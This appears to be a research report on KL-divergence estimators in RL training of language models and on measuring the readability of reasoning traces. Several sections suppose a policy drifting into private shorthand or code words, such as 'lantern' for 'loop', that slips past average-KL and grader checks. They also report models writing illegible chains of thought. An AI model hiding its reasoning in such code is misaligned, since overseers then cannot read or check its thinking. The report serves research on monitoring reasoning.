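The only adjustable number in the two-token policy is its probability of writing A. A positive gradient in the table below means that the penalty lowers this probability from 0.9 toward the base model's 0.5.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Gradient of |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | 0 | nothing |
| k1 in the reward | 2.20 | KL(policy \|\| base) |
| k2 in the loss | 2.20 | KL(policy \|\| base) |
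| k3 in the loss | 4.44 | KL(base \|\| policy) |
| k3 in the reward | −2.25 | KL(policy \|\| base) − KL(base \|\| policy) |

When k1 is used in the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise but doesn't pull the policy toward the base model. The base model's probability is constant, so only ln policy(token) changes. Its derivative is the change in the token's probability divided by that probability. Averaging over the policy's tokens multiplies each term by the same probability, which leaves the sum of all the changes in probability. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Single updates are not zero. If the policy picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, the derivative with respect to A's probability is 1.11 when A is sampled and −10 when B is sampled.

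When k1 is part of the reward, each A lowers the policy's reward by 0.588 × β and each B raises it by 1.609 × β. Reinforcement learning therefore makes B more common, which is the right direction, and the effect has the right strength on average.

When k3 is used in the loss, its −ln r term is the same as k1 and contributes nothing to the gradient on average. The derivative of the remaining r term, averaged over the policy's tokens, is the gradient of KL(base || policy). Tang and Munos call the resulting pull toward the base model incidental, because it comes entirely from a term that Schulman added to reduce noise.

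k3 is never negative, and it is largest for the token to which the policy gives less probability than the base model does. Used as a penalty, k3 subtracts 2.391 × β from the reward for a B and 0.143 × β for an A, so training makes B even rarer and moves the policy further from the base model.

These problems arise because the policy being trained also writes the text. When a fixed model writes the text, k1 and k3 both give the right gradient for the KL from that model, according to *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026). Zhang and Ba also correct the estimators for text that the policy writes by multiplying them by a factor that always equals one but has its own gradient. *ResOPD* (2026) shows that three common top-k versions of reverse KL also have the wrong gradient.

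A penalty in the loss also tends to ignore how each token affects the KL at later positions, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows for the usual per-token penalty. In the two-position example, the policy writes B less often than the base model does, so the per-token penalty pushes it toward B with a gradient of 2.20. But B leads to a position with a KL of 2.76 nats. Including that gives 2.20 − 2.76 = −0.56, so the full sequence-level penalty pushes the policy away from B. Likewise, if one early token shifts a trace into shorthand, a per-token penalty on that token counts only its own improbability, not the shorthand that follows.

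### The same β with different results

Tang and Munos derive the policy that is optimal when the penalty is β × KL(base || policy). With λ as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, it is

best(response) = β × base(response) / (λ − reward)

In the earlier example of 17 × 23 with β at 0.1, the usual penalty produced a policy that was almost always correct and 1.20 nats from the base model. Under a KL(base || policy) penalty with the same β, the optimal policy answers correctly 93% of the time and ends at 0.90 nats. Plain sentences remain 300 times as likely as shorthand under both penalties, so neither is better for readability in this idealized setting. Real training recipes that put k3 in the loss follow neither formula exactly, because they apply the penalty token by token to text that the policy wrote.

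Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four of these combinations in real training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with rewards for correct final answers and β between 0.05 and 1. The results largely match the gradients:

- k1 in the loss made several runs unstable. Where training stayed stable, the model did about as well as with no penalty.
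- k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β.
- k3 in the loss and k1 in the reward both trained stably, but k1 in the reward scored higher. At a β of 0.05, Qwen's scores were 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, which it had not trained on. For Llama the gains were 16% and 4%.

The same two combinations also kept training stable when the text came from policies several updates old, where training without a penalty was unstable. But on a code-reasoning task, the model did best with no penalty. Shah and colleagues also compared the Qwen models trained with each of the two stable penalties. KL(base || policy) stayed lower with k3 in the loss, and the policy's output was less varied with k1 in the reward. They did not find that these differences explained the difference in scores, and they did not measure readability.

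The choice between using k3 in the loss and using a correct gradient matters less when the policy stays close to the base model. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a β of 0.001, the two methods gave similar curves of performance against KL. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large KL between the two. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, but k3 in the loss made little progress. Long training runs without a tight penalty are the most likely to change a model's language, and they may be closer to this second case.

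Researchers also disagree about whether each token's penalty should include the log-ratios of later tokens. Yao and colleagues included them, and their policies drifted less than with the usual penalty in the loss. Zhang and Ba advise against sequence-level penalties for long traces. In their comparison on questions that required a search engine, a method with a sequence-level penalty answered 10.6% correctly and ordinary GRPO answered 31.2%, although the two methods also used different reference models. GRPO also rescales the rewards for each question by their spread. If the KL term is part of the reward, it is rescaled too, so the same β produces a stronger penalty on some questions than on others.

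Two runs described as using a KL penalty with the same β may therefore have had different constraints, and one may have had none at all. Their logged KL values are not directly comparable. A fair comparison requires rescoring text from both policies with the same estimator.

### What else changes the reading

All of these estimators assume that the policy sampled the text from the same probabilities that the software uses to score it. According to the k3 documentation for the PyTorch software library, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result no longer estimates either direction of KL on text from any other source. The two-token example, in which the true KL is 0.368 nats throughout, shows how large the errors can be.

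| Source of the text | Share of A | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.900 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| An older version of the policy | 0.800 | 0.148 | 0.593 |
| The policy at temperature 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.561 | 0.171 |
| The policy with top-p of 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.588 | 0.143 |

Text from an older version of the model is common in large training runs, where some computers generate traces while others update the weights. Amini and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each reading by policy(response) / old policy(response). In the table, this correction brings the estimate back to 0.368. For long traces the factor is a product of thousands of ratios, which makes the corrected estimate very noisy.

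Developers can also lower the temperature or use top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Either can make the probabilities the software reports differ from those it used to draw the token. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the sampling software report the probabilities it used. The settings also change the text. Top-p sampling removes rare tokens, including strange ones, so a trace written with it may be more readable than the traces from training. KL and readability scores should therefore come from the same text.

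The table also suggests an easy check. On the policy's own text, k1 and k3 have the same average. If their averages differ by more than noise can explain, the text probably came from another distribution, or the policy has nearly stopped writing something that the base model favors.

Even with identical weights and settings, two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token. Developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the differences to low-level code, the order of additions and numerical precision. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces one sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote about a competition problem, in which the two programs sometimes ranked different tokens as most probable. If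 the policy's probabilities come from one program and the base model's from the other, these differences become part of the KL estimate. A simple control is to run the whole procedure with the base model in place of the policy, which should give a KL of zero.

Some training logs label this disagreement KL. In verl, a popular training library, the "rollout_corr/kl" curve shows the KL between the sampling program and the training program, according to *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026). The curve does not involve the base model, so it could stay near zero while the policy moved far from that model.

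Researchers use both of the per-token averaging methods that gave different results for the invented traces. GRPO averages the penalty within each trace and then across traces, while Shah and colleagues divided by the number of tokens in the whole batch.

Estimates become less reliable when a policy is nearly certain of each token, because k3 then depends on very rare, very large values, as in the example where B has a probability of 0.001. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) found a similar weakness in a related measure. It calculated the KL between a model's answers with and without direct access to the prompt, to test whether the answers depended on the reasoning. On a model trained to repair code, the result rose and fell with the model's certainty about its answer, so it did not cleanly measure that dependence. The paper compared one model under two conditions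 rather than a policy with its base, but a KL from the base model could have the same problem. Reporting the policy's entropy as well, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, would let readers check whether the KL is following the policy's certainty.

### What a report of KL should state

A report should give the formula, since names for the direction vary: *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), for instance, calls KL(policy || reference) "forward". Readers also need to know:

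- which model is the reference, and whether it changed during training;
- the estimator, including the value of k and the treatment of the tail if it uses top-k lists;
- whether the figure is a total or an average per token, how the average weights long traces, and how long the traces are;
- which model wrote the text, on which prompts, and at what temperature and top-p;
- whether one program scored both models;
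- how much the figure varies between traces and between repeated runs;
- if training used a penalty, its β, its estimator and whether it was in the reward or the loss.

An adequate entry might read: "KL(policy || Qwen2.5-7B), exact sum over the vocabulary at each position, 0.012 nats per token over all tokens, mean length 2,100 tokens, 500 held-out problems, temperature 1, no top-p, both models scored in the same program; trained with k3 in the loss, β = 0.001." Researchers who save the traces and checkpoints can compute this figure after training, even if they didn't log it at the time.

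## Which words in a reasoning trace carry the divergence?

Averaging KL over all tokens can hide large changes in a few words, even though a reader would be most likely to notice those changes. Several research groups have compared base models with their RL-trained versions token by token to find where they differ.

### Most positions barely change

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, with two reasoning models that started from it. The reasoning models wrote 32 solutions to each problem in the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. At every position in those solutions, the researchers computed the next-token distributions of the base model and the reasoning model given the same preceding text, so the distributions could not differ simply because the models had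 taken different routes through a problem.

The researchers measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two:

JS = ½ × KL(base || average) + ½ × KL(policy || average)

They preferred Jensen-Shannon divergence to KL because it has the same value whichever model comes first, never exceeds ln 2 (0.693 nats), and stays finite when one model gives a token a probability of zero. Zeros were common because they applied top-p truncation (p = 0.7) before comparing the distributions.

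The upper limit keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the statistics, but hides how extreme they are. The table shows this for a choice between one token and all the others.

| Policy's probability for the token | Base model's probability | KL(policy \|\| base) | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.102 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.665 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.693 |

KL triples between the last two rows, while JS divergence hardly changes. JS divergence is therefore good for counting the positions that changed but poor for finding the strangest words at those positions.

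Divergence from the base model was close to zero at most positions in both reasoning models. These positions made up more than 83% of the total for the model trained with DAPO, a recipe with no KL penalty and a loose limit on how far a single update can raise a token's probability. They made up more than 98% for the model trained with SimpleRL, which puts stricter constraints on the policy. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, that leaves fewer than 170 changed positions for DAPO and fewer than 20 for SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues found the same sparsity on science questions, in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and in a Qwen3-8B model trained for much longer.

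Truncation can make two models look more alike than they are. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.75 and the policy gives it 0.99, top-p sampling at 0.7 keeps only that token for both models, so the divergence is zero. Without truncation, the KL would be 0.24 nats if there were only one alternative token. Meng and colleagues repeated the calculation with estimates of the full distributions and still found that the great majority of positions had a divergence near zero. But the text still came from truncated sampling, so it lacked the rare tokens that a policy can write during training.

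The limit on updates also affected how the divergence was spread. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a looser limit changed more positions than training it with a tighter one, but the largest shifts were smaller. Two runs could therefore have the same average divergence but quite different distributions across positions.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, also found sparse changes, this time in text that the base model had written. For four pairs of base and RL-trained models, they had each base model solve MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, always choosing its most probable token. The RL-trained model's most probable token was different at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. Where they differed, the RL-trained model's token was on average about second in the base model's ranking.

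Akgül and colleagues write that the trained policy's most likely token was never outside the base model's top five, but their table shows that it was at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. The higher figure is about one token in 830, so a long trace could contain several. Text written by the base model is also a poor place to look for odd wording, because the policy doesn't choose the tokens and so can't start a style of its own.

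### Openings, connectives and uncertain choices

In the solutions Meng and colleagues studied, the average divergence was highest near the beginning, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end. They connect the early peak with choosing an approach, and the late rise with formatting the answer and stopping. Divergence within individual solutions varied much less smoothly than the average, with isolated peaks throughout.

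Divergence was rare where the base model was nearly certain of the next token. Numerals, operators and the structural parts of formulas dominated the positions with low divergence. At positions where the JS divergence exceeded 0.1, the researchers found common function words, words to do with reasoning, and some fragments of equations. (The 0.9 against 0.5 example would just pass that threshold.)

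A list of words cannot predict which tokens will differ. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet the two models agreed closely at the great majority of its occurrences. Divergence depended more on whether the base model had several plausible continuations at that point. Akgül and colleagues found that the base model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times higher where the two models ranked different tokens first. Meng and colleagues also found divergence concentrated at high-entropy positions under SimpleRL, but DAPO overrode some of the base model's confident choices as well.

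Even at high-divergence positions, training mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At about 30% of these positions, the most likely token stayed the same and only its probability changed. The RL-trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. This is sharpening at the level of single tokens, and most of it should leave the text as readable as before.

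The exceptions are few, but they matter most for readability. Under DAPO, the base model gave the trained model's top token a probability below 0.01 at about 5% of the high-divergence positions. Since fewer than 17% of all positions changed noticeably, these tokens make up less than 1% of the text, or at most about eight tokens in 1,000. A rare word can be a perfectly good one, but if all eight were invented terms for the main objects in a problem, a reader could easily struggle to follow the reasoning.

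The divergence also became more concentrated during training. Meng and colleagues scored a fully trained DAPO model's solutions with its earlier checkpoints. Divergence from the base model rose throughout training, and it rose faster at the 95th and 99th percentiles than at typical positions. As the average rises in such a run, it increasingly reflects a small set of tokens.

### Supervised fine-tuning changes more of the text

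Further training does not always produce sparse changes. Meng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 42,000 reasoning traces distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The SFT model differed from the base model at far more positions than the DAPO model did, and by larger amounts. Its divergence was again highest near the start of the response but stayed elevated throughout. SFT also promoted more tokens from outside the base model's top three, and more that had very low probability under the base model.

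The weights changed more as well. The researchers added up the absolute changes in the weights and divided them by the combined size of the old and new weights. With equal amounts of data and equal numbers of training steps, the results were:

| Base model | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0014 | 0.0035 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0014 | 0.0094 |

These results fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but they don't show that SFT makes text less readable. The SFT model learned to imitate another model's traces, while the DAPO model learned from its own responses, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the text's source. Divergence throughout a trace may only mean that the trace now sounds like DeepSeek-R1. At the same KL per token, an SFT model would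 probably make many moderate changes of wording, and an RL-trained model would make fewer, more isolated ones.

### What happens when the tokens are swapped

A position can have high divergence without affecting the rest of the solution. To test whether the changed positions matter, Meng and colleagues had the base model write solutions but let the RL-trained model supply the next token wherever the JS divergence exceeded a threshold. They also ran the experiment with the models' roles swapped. The thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.1.

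| Exam and recipe | Main writer | Tokens swapped per solution | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base model | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | RL-trained model | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | RL-trained model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
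| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base model | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | RL-trained model | 31 | 4.73% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base model | 230 | 6.47% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | RL-trained model | 181 | 9.89% | 32% | under 4.5% |

The counts exclude swaps where both models had picked the same token. In the first row, these swaps made up about half of the 75 interventions per solution. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single token was responsible for the gain. Swapping tokens at random positions improved accuracy only slowly.

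Akgül and colleagues replaced the base model's token with the RL-trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and report that this recovered the RL-trained model's score exactly. Their method guaranteed that result. Both models always chose their most probable token, so the swaps reproduced the RL-trained model's solution word for word. In their more informative control experiment, they inserted a random alternative from the base model's top 20 tokens instead, and accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse.

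Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided this problem by letting the base model sample freely wherever both models ranked the same token highest. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO on 120 AIME problems. The RL-trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the RL-trained model alone. The swaps also affected the tokens that the base model wrote. Its solutions grew from an average of 3,248 tokens to 6,217, nearly as long as the RL-trained model's 6,504.

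Meng and colleagues write that the base model's substitute tokens were mostly plausible, and that a human reader would often consider them interchangeable with the originals. Yet about 30 such substitutions per solution were enough to wipe out the gains from SimpleRL. The claim about readers is an informal judgement, since the researchers looked at common pairs of swapped tokens and did not test readers. If it is right, much of the divergence lies in choices that affect whether the answer is correct but make little difference to how clearly the trace reads.

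The experiments do not show how the total KL divides between the swapped positions and the rest. Meng and colleagues prove that if the switching rule uses a KL threshold, the remaining sequence-level KL between the mixed text and the RL-trained model is at most the threshold times the average number of unswapped positions. With a threshold of 0.03 nats and 960 unswapped positions, the small differences could add up to 28.8 nats. They expect the real figure to be far lower, but their main experiments used JS divergence and don't report the remaining KL. It is therefore safer to conclude that most positions barely change than that a few positions carry nearly all the KL.

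### A new opening makes the rest less surprising

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) measured KL between trained and base models in both directions. They trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B with GRPO on mathematics problems, had the trained models solve MATH-500, and scored the solutions with the trained and base models. KL peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small after that.

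The peak came from a change in how solutions began. In Olmo-3-7B, training raised the probability of starting with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. The full stop in effect ends the prompt's last sentence. In Qwen3-14B, the probability of starting with "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58. Treating all other openings as a single alternative gives a KL divergence of 0.68 nats for Olmo-3-7B and 1.20 nats for Qwen3-14B. The actual divergences for the two opening tokens are at least that high.

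None of those nats came from strange wording. The number of nats also depends on accidents of the base model's training data, as another experiment by Wang and colleagues illustrates. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for a late stage of Olmo-3-7B's pretraining, then retrained the model. The probability of "Okay" after the full stop and line breaks fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. A policy that always wrote "Okay" at that position would have a token-level KL of 1.9 nats from the original model and 14.5 nats from the retrained one, even though the word would be equally readable in both cases.

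Reinforcement learning may favour one opening partly by accident. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit for a correct answer, including the first. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the most common first token became more probable during training, though it was only weakly tied to correctness. Wang and colleagues found a much stronger connection in Olmo-3-7B. Without RL training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78% when they made it begin with its "Okay" opening, compared with 75% for an RL-trained counterpart. On the harder AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues found that starting with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and later token choices contributed more. The effect of an opening seems to vary with the model and the task, and Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

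An opening can change the style of the rest of a response. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the base Olmo-3-7B model used phrases such as "let me double-check" in 97% of responses that began with the "Okay" opening, but in only 5% of those that began with "To". The model could already produce both styles, and the opening largely determined which one it used.

Token-level KL can fall while a new style persists because the base model assigns higher probability to that style once the policy's earlier text in the trace is written in it.

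To make the effect easy to calculate, suppose a simplified base model predicts text as if one writer in a thousand used shorthand and the rest wrote plainly. A shorthand writer clips 90% of words, as in "srt" for "sort", and a plain writer clips 1%. The policy always writes like the shorthand writer. The table shows a trace whose first few words are all clipped.

| Clipped words so far | Base model's probability that the next word is clipped | Token-level KL |
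|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 3.74 nats |
| 1 | 0.084 | 1.92 nats |
| 2 | 0.802 | 0.035 nats |
| 3 | 0.899 | under 0.0001 nats |

After three words, the base model's predictions nearly match the shorthand writer's, so further shorthand adds almost no divergence. The total log-ratio can never exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the trace is, because the base model gives every possible trace at least one thousandth of the probability that the shorthand writer gives it. Over 10,000 tokens, that is less than 0.0007 nats per token, even though every sentence is in shorthand. If only one writer in a million used shorthand, the limit would be 13.8 nats.

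Real base models adapt less neatly. Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in Olmo-3-7B's solutions. Inserting it in the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to around 70%. From the third paragraph on, accuracy fell to between 23% and 30%, and the model's internal activations moved only briefly towards those typical of reasoning traces. The existing text seems to have outweighed the new cue. The styles in these experiments also came from the training data. "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in one part of Olmo's data. A base model that has never seen a policy's private shorthand would have to learn it from the trace alone, which could take many more than three words.

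The early peak in KL also may not account for most of the total. Olmo-3-7B's responses with the "Okay" opening averaged 6,700 tokens, so an average of 0.0001 nats at each remaining token would add up to about as much as the 0.68 nats calculated for the opening. To test whether a style has persisted, researchers could score a passage from the middle of a trace as if it came directly after the question, without the earlier text that made the passage more predictable to the base model.

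### The same 50 nats spent in three ways

Suppose that a trace of 1,000 tokens has a total KL of 50 nats, or 0.05 per token. The divergence could be spread evenly, with a small change at every position, such as raising a token's probability from 0.5 to about 0.66. It could also come entirely from 13 openings and connectives, or from eight nouns that the policy has replaced with private code words, if the policy gives each changed word a probability of 1 and matches the base model everywhere else.

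| Where the divergence lies | KL at each changed token | Base model's probability for the word | Average KL | Total JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 tokens | 0.05 nats | varies | 0.05 nats | about 13 nats |
| 13 openings and connectives | 3.8 nats | 0.021 | 0.05 nats | 8.3 nats |
| 8 nouns | 6.2 nats | 0.002 | 0.05 nats | 5.5 nats |

If the divergence were spread evenly, it would be almost invisible, because the base model might well have written each sentence. If it came from new connectives, a sentence about a faulty sorting function might read, "Okay, so the loop stops one index before the end of the list." This is chattier than the base model's usual prose but just as clear. If it came from code words, the sentence might read, "The lantern stops one vantage before the end of the orchard." The grammar is intact and most of the words are ordinary, but a reader cannot tell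 what the sentence is about.

The average KL cannot distinguish these traces, and total JS divergence ranks them in the wrong order, with the code words lowest. The number of changed tokens separates the even spread from the other two traces, but those two have similar counts, 13 and eight. The largest token-level KL is higher for the code words, at 6.2 nats against 3.8, but an unusual technical term used correctly could easily reach 6.2 nats too.

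The eight code words would also have to differ from one another. If the policy used "lantern" for "loop" eight times, the base model would assign higher probability to the second and later uses, because the word would already appear in that role in its context. The total KL would then fall well below 50 nats, even though the reader would still have to work out what "lantern" meant.

Splitting the KL by type of content would give more information than any single average. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this for factual claims in *Features as Rewards*. They used reinforcement learning to make Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, produce fewer false statements. Another language model with web search then marked the names, dates and other specific claims in long factual answers as supported or unsupported. The researchers averaged the token-level KL separately over the two groups,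 with the model that wrote the text as the first argument.

| Text and formula | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's answers, KL(original \|\| trained) | 0.0127 nats per token | 0.0166 nats per token |
| Trained model's answers, KL(trained \|\| original) | 0.0151 nats per token | 0.0187 nats per token |

The models differed more on unsupported claims, where Prasad and colleagues wanted training to have an effect. The researchers describe the gap as 10% to 20%, but the figures in their table give 31% for the original model's answers and 24% for the trained model's. The averages varied widely between answers, with standard deviations of 0.007 to 0.012 nats, so the gap is a tendency across many answers and can't be used to classify an individual one.

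These were factual answers, not reasoning traces, but the same method would work on traces if someone labelled each word as, for example, a connective, symbol or noun. In the invented traces, the nouns would account for all 50 nats in one case and none in the other. But the KL on a noun would not show whether "lantern" was a code word or belonged to a problem about lanterns. To determine that, someone would have to judge what the sentence means to a reader.

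## How is the readability of reasoning measured?

Researchers measure readability mainly by having a reader grade each trace, or by testing whether a reader can use it to do something like finish the problem or spot an error. The reader is usually another language model, because people are slow and expensive. The two approaches can rank the same models quite differently, so whether KL tracks readability may depend on which one is used.

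### Grading by a language model

Emmons and colleagues wrote a grading prompt that any capable model can use. The grader gives each trace a legibility score from 0 to 4. A 4 means the whole trace is easy to follow, a 2 means some parts make no sense, and a 0 means the trace is gibberish or in a different language from the question. A separate coverage score records whether the trace contains every step needed to reach the answer.

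The prompt illustrates the difference between legibility and coverage with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4. The trace "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage, because it doesn't show where the 25 came from. A complete solution in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if the question was in English. A policy that learned to skip steps could therefore keep a perfect legibility score while its reasoning became harder to check.

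To test the grader, the researchers damaged good traces, for example by encoding the text, replacing words with random ones or switching languages every few words. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% to between 0 and 50%. The grader can evidently detect severe damage, but this test doesn't show whether it agrees with people about borderline traces.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, five reasoning models scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for readability, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2%. The researchers graded only traces that led to correct answers, so that a model's confusion on problems it could not solve would not lower its score. When they switched the grader to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the order of the models stayed the same, but Qwen3 235B dropped from 97.3% to 93.6%, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models under the first grader. Changing the grader partway through a study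 could therefore be mistaken for a change in readability.

Using several graders reduces the influence of any one of them. *CLORE* (2026) averages three commercial models' estimates of the percentage of a trace that is illegible or irrelevant to the task. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all three share, such as rating shorthand as legible when most people could not read it. Because the measure combines illegible and irrelevant text, it also counts a clear but irrelevant paragraph the same as gibberish.

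*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) evaluated 14 models and found that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters before returning to a coherent final answer. Claude models were more legible. Larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way, and harder questions led to more illegible text.

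Jose tested R1 on 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, without their multiple-choice options, and sampled three traces per question. GPT-4o graded the traces, giving higher scores to less legible text. It described some traces that scored 5 as "moderately legible". R1's traces averaged 4.30, and 29.4% scored above 7.

To test whether the illegible text helped the models, Jose also cut traces at a legibility threshold and had the models answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose took as a sign that the illegible portions contribute to performance. But the cut also left the models with less reasoning overall. Cutting fully legible traces at the same points would show how much of the drop comes from stopping early.

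### The same model on another server

A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist had used R1 extensively and found its traces fluent. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist re-ran Jose's experiment on R1 but changed the hosting provider, the company that runs the model on its own servers, from Targon to Novita.

| Provider | Mean illegibility | Traces scoring 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
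|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (re-run) | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. The 20.3% comes from nostalgebraist's count of Jose's data, and that count did not match the percentages in the paper. No trace from Novita scored above 5, and only three scored 5. In its comments on those three, GPT-4o mentioned complex chemical notation, convoluted naming and repetition, but not gibberish.

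Both providers had apparently compressed the model's weights to the same 8-bit format, so compression does not explain the difference. On the questions where Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. If one setup was faulty, it was probably Targon's.

Jose replied that the re-run was "pretty convincing" evidence that bad serving setups had contaminated the results, and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose had also learned that the grader inflated the scores of some traces that were legible but hard to follow. Jose still thinks illegible text might help a model reach an answer, even if clear reasoning would help it more. But the R1 scores are no longer good evidence that reinforcement learning made R1's traces illegible.

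Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a confirmed serving fault from August 2025. A misconfiguration on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Claude models sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts, or obvious syntax errors into code. The company's evaluations did not detect the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

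A serving fault can make text unreadable without changing the trained weights. Legibility then falls while the policy's true KL from the base model stays the same. The measured KL could mislead in either direction, for reasons unrelated to training. Suppose a faulty server inserts a token to which the policy and the base model both give a probability of one in a million. If researchers rescore the text with the correct weights, the log-ratio for that token is zero, and KL seems useless for detecting the unreadable text. If they use the probability that the faulty server recorded, say 0.3, the log-ratio is ln(0.3/0.000001), or 12.6 nats, and KL seems excellent for detecting it.

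### Giving part of a trace to a weaker model

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measures how much a trace helps a weaker model. The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. They gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, each problem with the first three sentences of a trace that had led to the right answer, then with the first six, and so on to the end. Each time, the small model continued the reasoning and gave an answer. The researchers define a trace's transfer utility as the small model's average accuracy over all these portions.

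The invented figures below show how the measure works.

| Trace | Accuracy after a quarter | After half | After three quarters | After all | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains each step | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| Uses private shorthand until the answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| States the answer first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A trace that opens with the answer gets the best score although it explains nothing. To catch such cases, Roytburg and colleagues added a second measure of how much the point at which the small models first succeed varies across a model's traces. They also measured efficiency by the length of the traces, the share of sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one, and the number of times the model changes its approach.

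No model did well on everything. The table compares two of the most accurate models, with ranks out of 12.

| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 70% |
| Transfer utility | 10th | 3rd |
| Spread of first correct answers | 5th | 10th |
| Short traces | 4th | 11th |
| Little repetition | 1st | 8th |
| Few changes of approach | 4th | 6th |

GPT-OSS-120B writes short traces with little repetition, but small models have trouble continuing them, and the paper's text ranks it 11th on transfer utility. DeepSeek-R1 writes long, repetitive traces that help small models much more. Readability depends partly on what the reader needs, since a busy person might prefer the short traces and a student the long ones.

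Transfer utility correlated with trace length at 0.68. Length explained only part of the differences between models, because their ranking after adjusting for length still correlated at 0.73 with the original ranking. Total KL also grows with length, so a study comparing it with transfer utility might find that traces became more readable as KL rose, simply because both measures were higher for longer traces.

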